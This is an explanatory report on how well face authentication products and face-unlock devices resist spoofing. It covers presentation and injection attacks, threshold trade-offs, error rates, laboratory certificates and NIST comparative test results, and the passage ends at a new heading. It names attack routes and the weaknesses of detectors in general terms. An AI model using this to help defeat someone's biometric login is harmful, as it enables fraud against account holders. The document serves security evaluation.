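# How well commercial face authentication services and face-unlock devices resist spoofing and manipulation

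## How face authentication products work and where they can be attacked

Face authentication uses a camera to check that a person is the enrolled user they claim to be, or one of the people enrolled on a device. People use it to unlock phones and laptops, approve payments in banking apps and open office doors. A glance is quicker than a passcode, which matters because people often need to get into their devices more than a hundred times a day, according to Apple's *Biometric security*. But a face is not secret, since anyone can photograph one or find a picture of one online. A product therefore has to establish both that the face is the enrolled user's and that a live person is present. *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, lists these as separate things to test, and a product can do well on one and badly on the other.

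### One attempt, from camera to decision

Suppose a bank's app asks a customer for a selfie before it releases a large transfer. The phone's camera captures a short video. Software finds the face, locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and uses them to crop the picture and turn the face upright. Liveness detection then checks that a live person is in front of the camera, not a photo, screen or mask. If the attempt passes, a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers. The product compares this list with the one it stored at enrolment, when the customer first registered, and accepts the customer if the similarity score is above the matching threshold.

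Some vendors sell these steps separately. *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, returns a liveness score and one good frame from the video, which the bank can send for matching. The bank has to match that same frame, because a liveness result for one image is not evidence about another.

The conversion to numbers discards almost all of the image data. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a scene of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers and finally to a single score. Developers train the network to produce similar lists of numbers for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people, regardless of lighting or hairstyle. But a system cannot be very sensitive to the small differences between identical twins and also ignore make-up, as AWS's *Rekognition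 face matching* points out.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. With *x* for the new list and *y* for the enrolled one, the rule is:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad \text{accept if } S > \tau$$

Here *x · y* is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, ‖*x*‖ and ‖*y*‖ are the lengths of the arrows, and τ is the matching threshold. Arrows in the same direction score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Some systems instead measure the distance between the lists and accept a match if it is below a threshold (*CipherFace*, 2025).

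A hypothetical product has a match threshold of 0.60. The enrolled user scores 0.80 in good light and 0.57 in a dim hallway, and a stranger who looks similar scores 0.55. The product rejects the stranger, but it also rejects the user in the hallway. After some complaints, the operator lowers the threshold to 0.50. The product now accepts the user in both lighting conditions, but the stranger can also get in without a photo, a mask or any skill.

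A match threshold means little outside its own system. *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system, reports a match above 0.35, while *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which is used to find missing people in crowds, requires 0.72, although both use the same kind of face model. AWS uses a scale from 0 to 100 and lets customers set the threshold, so two banks can buy the same service and have different levels of security. AWS suggests, for example, 95 for identity checks and 80 for sorting photos.

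The comparisons described so far are one-to-one, between a face and the reference for one claimed identity. A one-to-many search compares the face with everyone enrolled, so a door can open for any employee without a card. Microsoft's *What is the Azure Face service?* describes groups of up to 1 million people. Each additional person increases the chance of a false match. If a stranger has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any one enrolled user, and the chances are independent, the stranger has about a 1 in 100 chance of matching at least one of 1,000 users. Laptops with Windows Hello, Microsoft's face sign-in, compensate by raising the threshold when more people enrol, according to Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication*. A search can also check a claimed identity. In a design that AWS describes for delivery drivers, the score must pass the threshold and the search must return the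 expected person.

### Passive and active liveness checks

A passive liveness check, such as Sightengine's *Face Liveness Detection*, only requires the user to look at the camera. It may look for the flat, reflective surface of a print or screen and estimate depth, as GBG's *Liveness verification* describes for its selfie check. An active check requires the user to respond to prompts. In the AWS check, users move their face into an oval on the screen and hold still while the screen shows a series of coloured lights, and the camera records the lights' reflections off the skin.

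*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that passive models working on single images only search for traces of a fake and never verify that anyone is present. It recommends such models only for low-value transactions on trusted cameras. Xu and colleagues work for AWS, which sells an active check, so they are not neutral. Their argument still seems right, because a passive check cannot detect a fake that leaves no traces. An active check at least requires the fake to respond on cue, but this is less of an obstacle now that software can generate a convincing synthetic face in real time.

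Liveness detection also has a threshold, with the same trade-off as matching. AWS suggests 50 or 60 to catch presentation attacks and some injected video, and 80 or 90 to catch more sophisticated injected fakes. For outdoor use, where sunlight can wash out the coloured lights and make genuine users fail, it suggests 50 or 60. The same product may therefore be weaker at a sunny entrance than in an office. In July 2025, AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness launches accuracy improvements and new challenge setting* (2025) introduced an alternative to the movement-and-light check, but still described movement and light as the most accurate. An outsider can't tell which setting an app uses from the vendor's name alone.

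### Four forms of product and three types of camera

A cloud face service runs matching or liveness detection on the vendor's servers, and other companies' apps call it through an interface (API). A software development kit (SDK) is vendor code that a developer builds into an app to capture and check faces. The two are often used together, with the SDK recording the video and the server scoring it. Phones and laptops with face unlock do all the processing on the device. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, an iPhone compares faces in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, and the face data never leaves the device. Smart locks and access-control terminals can also check faces on the device, with the camera, software and enrolled faces in one box beside the door.

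The type of product largely determines which camera it uses. Cloud services and apps have to work with whatever camera the user has. AWS requires little more than a front-facing colour camera that records 15 frames a second at 320 by 240 pixels. A colour camera records visible light as a flat picture, in which a good print or a bright screen can look nearly the same as a real face. Detecting the spoof then depends on how well the software picks up small signs such as glare, paper texture or odd movement.

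Infrared cameras, common in laptops, record light just beyond the visible range. Microsoft says it uses them because the picture stays consistent in dim or uneven light and because a face in a photo or on an LCD screen does not show up in infrared. It claims only that this helps against "the most accessible attacks". An infrared picture is also still flat. Microsoft describes its system as using a pattern of light and dark around points on the face and does not mention measuring depth, although Windows Central's *Windows Hello face unlock no longer works in the dark* describes the Windows sensors as making a 3D scan much like the iPhone's. Since an update in April 2025, Windows has required a colour camera to detect the face as well. Sign-in may therefore fail in dark rooms, and Windows can now brighten the screen to light the user's face, as Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello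 facial recognition* explains.

A depth camera measures shape. Apple's system projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to make a depth map, and also takes an infrared picture. A photo or a screen is flat, so the depth map reveals it. A mask is three-dimensional, so depth alone cannot show whether the surface is skin, and Apple runs a separate neural network trained to resist both photos and masks.

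### Five points of attack

The most obvious place to attack is in front of the camera, by showing it a print, a screen or a mask. This is called a presentation attack. The international standards on presentation attack detection (PAD), the part of liveness detection aimed at such fakes, cover only these attacks. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) assumes that the sensor works properly and excludes attacks on the sensor or its connection to the rest of the system.

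The *injection attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the attack as supplying untrusted biometric information or media, such as a forged video of a user, to a program or process. The attack bypasses the camera, so the product never receives a picture of the real scene and better optics do not help. The false images can enter before the app, inside it or after it, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*.

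Attacks on enrolment are harder to notice, because once the wrong face is stored, every later comparison works as designed but accepts the wrong person. In a related attack called morphing, someone enrols a blended picture that matches two people. The ISO/IEC series does not cover this either. Enrolment can also continue after setup. When Face ID, Apple's face unlock, narrowly fails to recognise someone who then enters the correct passcode, it takes another capture and adds it to the stored data, so the passcode protects the reference face as well as the phone.

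Attacks on the matching model exploit the neural network that turns a face into numbers. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reviews images with changes too small for people to notice that lead the network to a wrong answer. The attacker may want to avoid recognition or to pass as another user, but only passing as another user gets them through a login. The changes still have to reach the model, so in practice the attacker combines them with an injection attack or wears them as a pattern in front of the camera. An attacker with access to the training data can also corrupt the model before deployment.

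The remaining target is the software on the device or server. An attacker who controls it can replace a processing step or change a rejection to an acceptance, no matter how good the face recognition is.

Cloud face services and apps with a software kit are open to presentation attacks and especially to injection, because the video comes from a device that the attacker may own. Xu and colleagues note that an operating system cannot verify the source of a camera image when the attacker controls the device. AWS's *Face Liveness Shared Responsibility Model* makes its customers responsible for securing the device that sends the video, which is difficult for a bank whose customers use their own phones. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility for Face liveness detection* warns that a tampered app can make the liveness result untrustworthy, and recommends its mobile kit over the browser version, which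 lacks some protections. Attackers can also target enrolment where users register remotely, and the matching model, since anyone with an account can submit images and see the results.

It is harder to inject fake images into a phone or laptop if the camera is bound to the system that compares faces. Apple's camera digitally signs its data and captures pictures and depth maps in a random sequence. The binding is looser in laptops that accept external cameras. The main risk for phones and laptops is presentation attacks, followed by someone who knows the passcode enrolling a new face. Locks and access-control terminals are also open to presentation attacks, often with nobody watching, and anyone who gets into their management functions can enrol a new face. Strangers can also physically reach the devices that run the software. Xu and colleagues rate attacks on software as unlikely, and presentation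 attacks and injected synthetic faces as highly likely, but their ratings are for remote checks with well-protected servers and should not be applied to locks and terminals.

### Error rates and why they do not compare

Each common error rate covers only part of this. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of attempts by other people, without disguise, that the product wrongly accepts. Vendors often quote a false acceptance rate instead, which also accounts for repeated attempts and failed captures. Microsoft puts this rate below 1 in 100,000 for Windows Hello and describes it as the chance that a random person with the device gets in, which doesn't include attempts using fakes.

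ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines three of the rates used to test systems against fakes. APCER is the share of presentation attacks of one kind that liveness detection mistakes for live people. BPCER is the share of genuine users that liveness detection rejects. IAPAR is the share of impostor presentation attacks of one kind that the whole system accepts, including both liveness detection and matching. Academic papers usually report "attack success rate", the share of attack attempts that succeed, but the definition of success varies between studies.

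The invented counts below all describe one product at one setting. The mask attacks consist of ten attempts on each of 20 enrolled users.

| Rate | Who or what is at the camera | Part tested | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMR | Strangers, undisguised | Matching | 10 of 100,000 attempts accepted | 0.01% |
| BPCER | Genuine users | Liveness detection | 30 of 1,000 attempts rejected | 3% |
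| APCER, photos | Printed photos | Liveness detection | 4 of 200 attempts passed | 2% |
| APCER, masks | Masks | Liveness detection | 60 of 200 attempts passed | 30% |
| IAPAR, masks | Masks | Whole system | 24 of 200 attempts accepted | 12% |
| Attack success rate, masks | Masks | Whole system | 11 of 20 users impersonated at least once | 55% |

The 0.01% and 55% figures are both accurate, so a vendor could advertise the first while a critical paper reports the second. The last three rows differ even though they come from the same 200 attempts. Liveness detection accepted 60 masks, matching then rejected 36 of them because they did not resemble the user closely enough, and the 24 that passed both checks were spread over 11 people.

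Averages across kinds of attack can also mislead. Pooling the photos and masks gives 64 errors in 400 attempts, or 16%, which is not the error rate for either. ISO/IEC gives the example of a system that catches 90% of attacks overall but misses every instance of one kind out of ten, and a rival that catches 85% of each kind. The first is less secure, because an attacker who learns which kind it misses will use that kind every time. A product can also achieve a low attack error rate by rejecting genuine users, and one that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero. The 2023 standard therefore adds a combined measure, IAPAR plus the share of genuine users whom the full system rejects. In a worked example from ID R&D, a vendor of liveness detection, these are 0.3% and 4.25%, for a total of 4.55%.

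Attack success rates need the most care because both the unit of counting and the matching threshold can change them. *Ghost Attack* (2026) scores the same attacks per frame, over 8,482 frames, and per video, where a single accepted frame counts as a breach. It uses a threshold that gives an FMR of 5%, at which the system would accept one in twenty undisguised strangers. Even two properly measured APCERs may not be comparable. ISO/IEC warns that the rates depend on the tester's skill and the particular fakes used, and that another laboratory may not reproduce them.

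## What a laboratory certificate proves

Vendors of liveness detection most often cite a letter from a testing laboratory as evidence. The letter is about a page long and typically reports that the product blocked every fake the laboratory tried in a test that followed the ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard. Many of these letters come from iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado. They are useful because the laboratory, rather than the vendor, chooses the attacks, but vendors often present them as proof of more than the laboratory tested.

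### A standard without a pass mark

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the international standard on PAD, sets out principles for measuring how well a product detects presentation attacks, rules for reporting the results and a classification of known attacks (ISO/IEC, 2023). It does not cover the security of the system as a whole. It sets no pass mark, so a laboratory could follow the standard and still report that a product accepted half of all masks.

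No product can be "ISO certified". NIST oversees the accreditation of American laboratories for these tests, and it forbids iBeta and its clients from claiming that ISO standards certify, approve or endorse a product, according to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022). They may claim only that the product conforms to or complies with the standards.

The levels in the letters do not come from the standard either. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a vendor's glossary entry, attributes them to iBeta's own testing programme and says that crediting them to the standard is the industry's most repeated mistake. iBeta made the same mistake in its 2022 guide. Other schemes, including Android's biometric classes, a Chinese standard for smart locks and the US guidelines NIST SP 800-63-4, set their own requirements.

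### What each level allows the attacker

At Level 1, iBeta's testers use simple fakes such as photos, paper masks and short videos on a screen. For each kind of attack, they can spend up to $30 on materials and eight hours. At Level 2 the limits are $300 and 24 hours, and the attacks include three-dimensional masks and computer-animated faces. iBeta's letters from 2025 and 2026 confirm the time limits, and Biometric Update's *RealSense, Unikrew, Pixel confirmed to iBeta biometric PAD Level 2* gave the $300 limit as current in March 2026. With five kinds of attack, a Level 2 tester can spend at most $1,500 and 120 hours on one phone. A criminal group could easily spend more if a single successful transfer would cover the cost.

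Unlike ISO, the FIDO Alliance runs a certification scheme with a pass mark. Its laboratories test the whole system, including matching, and also measure how often it accepts strangers who aren't using a spoof.

| | iBeta Level 1 | iBeta Level 2 | FIDO certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part tested | Liveness detection | Liveness detection | Whole system |
| Kinds of attack | 6 | 5 | 14 |
| Test subjects | 10 | 10 | 15 |
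| Attack attempts | 900 | 750 | 2,100 |
| Highest error rate allowed (2022) | 0% | 1% | 15% at Level 1, 7% at Level 2 |

iBeta's recent letters match its attempt counts in the table, but the pass marks come from its 2022 guide. The FIDO Alliance has revised its requirements since then, with version 4.1 dated January 2025, so a buyer should look up the limit in whichever version a certificate cites.

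At 150 attempts of each kind, FIDO's 15% limit would allow 22 successful fakes and its 7% limit would allow ten. These limits are looser than iBeta's, but FIDO's laboratories try almost three times as many kinds of attack and tailor four of them to the product, and iBeta itself calls the FIDO route more rigorous. A small measured error across FIDO's 14 kinds may be more reassuring than a zero across iBeta's five. If iBeta's 1% limit applies to the total, it is also less strict for any single kind of attack. Seven of 750 attacks could succeed, and if all seven were of one kind, the APCER for that kind would be 4.7%.

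iBeta added a Level 3 in June 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a post that iBeta sponsored, describes custom-made realistic masks, fakes that imitate the movements an active check demands, and looser limits on money and time. Incode, an identity verification company, passed on iOS and Android in February 2026 with no errors in 900 attacks, according to Mobile ID World's *Incode Says Deepsight Cleared iBeta’s Toughest PAD Test on iOS and Android*.

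BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, also offers a Level 3 test. Its test of one vendor's kit, TrueID, consisted of 100 attacks of four kinds on eight subjects, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance*. Both laboratories follow the same standard, but one used nine times as many attacks as the other in its Level 3 test.

### One letter, line by line

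On 6 October 2025, iBeta (2025) issued a typical Level 2 letter to IDENTY, which sells a software kit for checking faces. The letter opens with iBeta's accreditation under NVLAP, a NIST programme. That accreditation covers the laboratory's competence to run the test, and NIST has not examined the product.

iBeta tested Identy.io Face SDK v6.3.0 on a Samsung Galaxy S20 running Android 12 and an iPhone 15 running iOS 17.5.1. Both phones used "the same backend server component", for which iBeta gives no version number. The omission matters because a vendor can update its server without announcing it. In a letter for another vendor, Facia, iBeta (2024) did identify the server's model by a unique code.

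iBeta tested passive liveness detection from 23 September to 6 October 2025. Its testers used "mid-level methods" and had up to 24 hours for each kind of attack. The subjects were cooperative and supplied high-quality samples of their own faces. This makes the test harder for the product, since a real attacker may have to work from whatever pictures of the victim are online. The letter gives the number of kinds of attack, five, but does not name them. A buyer who is worried about one particular kind of mask cannot tell whether iBeta tried it.

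The testers alternated one genuine attempt with three fakes until they had made 150 fake and 50 genuine attempts for each kind of attack on each phone. An attack counted as successful if the app displayed "Authenticated". None of the 1,500 attacks, 750 on each phone, succeeded, so the APCER was 0%.

iBeta also measured the BPCER but left it for the full report. Without it, a reader of the letter cannot tell how many genuine users the product rejected to achieve its zero. IDENTY supplied a figure in its own announcement, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *Identy.io Earns Perfect Score in NIST-Certified Biometric Anti-Spoofing Test*: one rejection in 550 genuine trials, or about 0.2%. If that is right, the product did not get its zero by being too strict. The design in the letter implies 500 genuine trials, though, and a careful buyer would ask for the full report to clear this up.

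The announcement also calls the result a NIST certification and lists AI-generated deepfakes among the attacks the product blocked. iBeta's letter doesn't mention deepfakes. The testers may have shown the camera a synthetic face on a screen, but that would still be a presentation attack.

IDENTY's letter covers only liveness detection, so it doesn't show whether the product can tell one person from another. iBeta (2024) tested the whole system for Advance Intelligence, a vendor in Southeast Asia. After enrolling the subjects, it attacked each one ten times with each of five kinds of fake, for 60 attempts per kind and 300 per phone. No attack was accepted (an IAPAR of 0%). This test is closer to what a bank wants to know, but it had fewer attempts, and matching may have stopped fakes that liveness detection missed.

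### A later version or a different phone

iBeta is blunt about other versions. Its finding is "ONLY valid for the version that was tested", and newer or older ones may fail, according to iBeta (2021). It advises buyers to compare the version on offer with a table on its website, which also lists the BPCER limit used in each test. Some clients choose not to publish their letters there, so a product's absence from the table does not prove that it failed or was never tested.

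Vendors can update their software quickly, so a bank shown a laboratory letter in a sales pitch may be reading about an older version than the one on offer. The 2024 letter for Advance Intelligence covers versions 3.1.5 to 3.1.6.5 of its liveness kit. By June 2026, when BixeLab's test of the kit became public, the iOS version was 8.5.7 and the Android version was 4.1.5.

The letter for version 6.3.0 of IDENTY's kit shows that in October 2025 the vendor could build a product that withstood these attacks. That makes it more likely that a later version, say a hypothetical 6.4, withstands them too. But a buyer of 6.4 can't assume the 0% result still holds, because the vendor may have retrained the model, or lowered the liveness threshold after complaints from genuine users. The app's developer may also have chosen a different threshold from the one in the test.

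A test result may also not hold on a different phone, because its camera may be worse at picking up the signs of a fake. If no attack succeeds on an iPhone 15, that is decent evidence about phones with similar cameras but weak evidence about a cheap Android phone. IDENTY's letter covers two phones. In August 2026, iBeta (2026) issued a Level 1 letter for Verigram's liveness check after testing it in one browser on one iPhone.

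The FIDO Alliance partly addresses this problem by offering "delta" certification for minor updates, according to its *Battling Deepfakes with Certified Identity Verification*. If a FIDO-certified vendor's current version lacks this certification, a buyer can reasonably ask why.

### What zero successes can show

A product that blocks 150 attacks out of 150 may still have a flaw that 150 attempts were too few to reveal. Suppose that each attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

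$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is about 2% for 150 attempts, about 0.33% for 900, and almost 5% for the 60 attempts per kind in the whole-system test. The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three, and the FIDO Alliance uses it for false acceptance rates.

These limits are upper bounds, not estimates of the true rate, which may be zero. But a product that accepted 2% of such fakes would still get a perfect result in about one test out of 20. An attacker with 35 tries at that product would have a slightly better than even chance of getting in, or about a 10% chance if the app locked after five tries.

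The 0.33% figure pools six kinds of attack. A product that missed 2% of one kind and none of the other five would average 0.33%, so the relevant limit for any single kind is still 2%.

Even 2% is optimistic, because the attempts are not fully independent. At Levels 1 and 2, the 150 attempts are split among ten subjects, 15 each, and a product that rejects a fake of someone once will probably reject it again. At the extreme, if the product always responds the same way to fakes of the same person, 150 attempts provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit rises to 26%. The actual limit is somewhere between 2% and 26%, and readers can't calculate it from the letter.

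Retries also make it easier to pass by luck. Biometric Update reported that iBeta's clients may retry twice after failing the preparatory review and once after failing the test. A product with a true error rate of 0.33% has a 5% chance of blocking 900 attacks in a row in one test, and nearly a 10% chance of doing so at least once in two. In practice a vendor would probably fix the flaw before retrying. A certificate may not show whether the product passed on its first attempt, and IDENTY's letter, for example, does not.

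None of this arithmetic applies to kinds of attack that the laboratory did not try. For those the error rate could be anything.

### Testing for injection attacks

Injection is the most important attack that the ISO/IEC tests omit. A product could detect every mask and still accept a forged video as if it had come from the phone's camera. Some presentation tests measure whether the software can detect synthetic faces, but not whether it checks where its images come from.

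The European standards body CEN addressed injection attacks with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) records its approval in October 2024 for provisional application, with an initial validity of three years. The Swedish standards institute, SIS, approved its own edition in February 2026 and lists it as valid in *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). Test reports cite editions from different years, so it is worth checking which one a laboratory used.

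The specification distinguishes the false media, such as a synthetic face, from the method of getting them into the system. A product can defend itself by detecting either one. The specification gives guidance on planning tests of both defences and on checking that the product still accepts genuine users. It excludes presentation attacks, so a vendor needs a separate test for those. It also excludes evaluation of cryptographic components such as secure chips, which some products rely on to prove where an image came from.

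iBeta launched tests against the specification in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another post that iBeta sponsored, explains that the levels depend on a score for each attack, based on factors such as the time and expertise it requires. Level 2 covers attacks up to a certain score, and Level 3 adds harder ones. If any part of the system stops an attack, iBeta counts it as blocked, even if the dedicated injection detection missed it. That makes sense for a bank buying the whole system. It is less informative for a developer who plans to take one component and build the rest.

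These levels do not correspond to the PAD levels. BixeLab's general manager, Somya Singh, said so in a webinar and added that a high level "does not mean a more dangerous artefact" (Biometric Update, *BixeLab clarifies levels in biometrics testing, launches compliance platform*). The level reflects the effort behind an attack, and a low-effort attack can do just as much damage.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in preparation and, as of June 2026, was planned for publication in 2027. Kévin Carta, director of the testing laboratory CLR Labs, is the editor of both this standard and the European specification, according to conference slides on NIST's website. David Yambay of iBeta, who is working on the ISO/IEC standard, expects it to be more rigorous and comprehensive than the European specification, which he called "a stopgap measure", although the drafters were still discussing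 many of the new standard's details.

Accreditation for injection tests also lags behind accreditation for PAD tests. According to BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025) for the vendor FaceTec, NVLAP does not accredit laboratories for injection tests under CEN/TS 18099. BixeLab therefore describes its test as "in close alignment" with the specification, and used the same wording in 2026 for Advance Intelligence. A reader has to rely more on the laboratory's reputation with an injection letter than with a PAD letter.

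Demand for testing is growing anyway, partly because of European rules. Qualified trust service providers supply services such as legally recognised electronic signatures in the EU. They have until the end of 2026 to have their biometric checks tested for presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching performance, according to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. In *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, Burt (2026) counted only eight vendors that had passed an independent injection attack assessment as of September 2026.

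### BixeLab's test of Idemia

On 5 October, the French biometrics vendor IDEMIA Public Security announced "independent validation" of its WebCapture software kit against deepfakes and biometric fraud (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). BixeLab tested the kit with injection attacks, and it blocked them all, according to *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026).

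How impressive this result is depends on how many attacks BixeLab made, how many methods it used and which devices it tested. Its injection tests differ greatly in size. For FaceTec, BixeLab made 48 attempts with four kinds of false media, on Android, iOS and desktop browsers. For Aware, another vendor, it made 600 attempts with ten kinds of media and four methods (ID Tech Wire, 2026). None succeeded in either test. By the formula above, zero successes in 48 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 6%, and zero in 600 with a rate of up to 0.5%. Anyone considering WebCapture because of the October result should ask Idemia for BixeLab's letter and check it for these details.

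The number of attempts probably matters less for injection attacks than for masks. A mask may work on one try and fail on the next because of the light or the angle. An injection method is software, so one that gets past an app's defences will often work every time until the vendor fixes the flaw. The range of methods tested is more useful to know than the number of attempts, because fifty attempts with one method may reveal little more than five, while a method the laboratory did not try could succeed every time.

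The result also provides no evidence about fakes shown to the camera. For those, Idemia has a letter in which iBeta (2020) reported no successes in 750 Level 2 attacks on the same kit, running on an iPhone 8. The letter is now six years old and mainly of historical interest.

### "A false sense of security"

FaceTec has been the loudest critic of these certificates. Its *Liveness Detection Security Report* (2023) argues that relying on iBeta and ISO/IEC 30107-3 "creates a false sense of security", because the tests leave out injected video and digital deepfakes, which criminals can use on a large scale. The report recommends a public bounty instead, and FaceTec runs one offering up to $600,000 to people who fool its product. FaceTec competes with the vendors whose certificates it criticises, and few of them could match that offer. It also advertises its own iBeta passes and cites laboratory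 letters as late as November 2025. It lists BixeLab's letter on injection attacks as a "Level 5" pass, although that level comes from FaceTec's own scale and does not appear in the letter.

Still, FaceTec is right about the scope of the tests, and its own record suggests they are also too small to find rare flaws. It passed iBeta's Level 1 in 2018. In mid-2020 two people claimed bounties for fooling its product with attacks of the simplest class, which Level 1 is meant to cover. FaceTec says it fixed the weakness. By 2023 it had counted more than 88,000 bounty attempts in that class, so about one in 44,000 succeeded. A test of 900 attacks would have had roughly a 2% chance of finding a flaw that rare, so iBeta did nothing wrong by missing it.

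FaceTec's bounty also has weaknesses. FaceTec decides what counts as a success and counts the successes itself, most of the 88,000 attempts may have been weak, and a criminal with a working attack might earn more by keeping it secret. A laboratory test involves fewer attempts, but competent testers make them and record the conditions.

The laboratories largely reply that buyers and vendors misread the results. BixeLab argues that a result holds only for the stated attacks, test procedure and product configuration, and complains that people compare and summarise results without these conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 biometric PAD tests are spiking, BixeLab offers guidance on interpretation*. BixeLab's letter for FaceTec includes a note that the letter is not a certification or an endorsement by any government agency. The standard's writers can make a similar defence, since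 its scope openly excludes injection and overall system security.

This is fair, but the caveats are in the letter and the scope statement, while most customers see only the vendor's announcement. The laboratories now largely agree with FaceTec about injection. Singh considers injection testing as necessary as PAD testing, and both iBeta and BixeLab sell it. Singh and BixeLab's chief executive, Ted Dunstone, also want vendors to keep their evidence up to date. Dunstone told the webinar that one financial institution faced a flood of deepfakes and other AI-enabled fraud within a week of launching a new digital service. Laboratories have a commercial interest in more frequent testing, but an attacker can change methods much faster than a vendor can get a new letter.

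## What comparative tests by governments and universities found

NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and several universities have run comparative tests of liveness detection, in which many vendors' products face the same attacks. Buyers can see from the results how much the products differ and how well an ordinary one does. A laboratory letter covers one product, and the vendor that paid for it can withhold a bad result. The best entrants in the comparative tests did about as well as their certificates suggest, but many others did much worse.

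The tests take two main forms. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) calls them technology tests and scenario tests. In a technology test, the organisers run software on a fixed collection of images. In a scenario test, volunteers use the product in conditions that imitate real use. Technology tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and most of the published figures come from them.

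### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

The usual baseline is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), a technology test of 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, all named in the report. Developers anywhere in the world could submit up to two algorithms for free over eight weeks. Amazon, Microsoft and FaceTec did not enter, so the results provide no evidence about their products.

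The developers submitted only software that judges a stored picture or video. NIST ran it on 21,218 genuine images and about 20,000 attack images of nine kinds. Nearly 8,000 of the attack images, covering five kinds, were for the impersonation task, which is the one relevant to logins. The other task was to detect people hiding their identity, for example to avoid a watchlist match.

NIST at first meant to keep all the kinds of attack secret so that developers could not tune their software to them. It later described the kinds that several developers detected well. For impersonation, these were photos or screens, and flexible silicone masks. The other three kinds remain undisclosed, and most algorithms did badly on them. Buyers therefore cannot learn from the test which fakes defeat most passive software.

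To compare the algorithms fairly, NIST set each one's threshold so that it rejected 1% of genuine images, then counted the fakes it missed. The table gives the results for three of the strongest algorithms, along with the tenth-best result for each kind of fake. A "≥" marks an algorithm outside the top ten, which missed at least as many fakes as the tenth.

| Kind of fake | Images | ID R&D (001) | CyberLink (002) | Kakao Brain (001) | Tenth-best |
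|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and screens | 1,417 | 0% | ≥0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| The same, cropped closer | 1,417 | 0.5% | ≥6% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Silicone masks | 207 | 2% | 1% | ≥6% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% | 18% | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% | 13% | ≥59% | 59% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% | 6% | 42% |

None of the three was best on every kind of fake. ID R&D's algorithm missed no photos or screens, but it missed 42% of two undisclosed kinds of fake. CyberLink's was the best on both undisclosed kinds but outside the top ten on photos and screens. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise first place in a NIST test even if its algorithm missed almost half of some other kind of fake.

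The ranking also depends on how many genuine users the operator is willing to reject. On undisclosed type 1, Kakao Brain came first when each algorithm could reject 1% of genuine images. One of iProov's two algorithms was outside the top ten, so it missed at least 47% of these fakes. NIST also set each threshold so that the algorithm missed only 1% of the fakes, and counted the genuine images it rejected. On that measure, the same iProov algorithm came first, rejecting 6.9%, and Kakao Brain came third, rejecting 10.5%.

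NIST gives bank account access as an example where the second measure is more suitable, because a missed fake is expensive. The first is a better fit for an airport gate, where staff must handle each false alarm. On the second measure, even the best algorithm, from Aware, had to reject 20% of genuine images to stop 99% of undisclosed type 4 attacks.

Some of the good scores depended on loose cropping or came from small samples. When NIST cropped the photos and screens more closely, every algorithm did worse, and one from Alice Biometrics went from no misses to outside the top ten. By the rule of three, a perfect score on 207 pictures of silicone masks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.4%, or more if the pictures show only a few different masks.

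Many products record a short video instead of a still, and NIST found that video helped some algorithms. One from Kasikorn Labs missed 10% of fakes in stills and 4% in videos of the same sessions. The miss rate of Kakao Brain's algorithm rose from 1% to 4%, but that is a difference of only about two of the 79 attack videos. Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation. Different algorithms evidently miss different fakes, so a bank might gain more from adding a second vendor than from switching to a slightly better one.

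These results are more than three years old, and a vendor's current product may differ greatly from the prototype it submitted. The April 2025 slides *FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025) still listed PAD among NIST's face benchmarks, but NIST does not appear to have published a second round.

### Two university benchmarks

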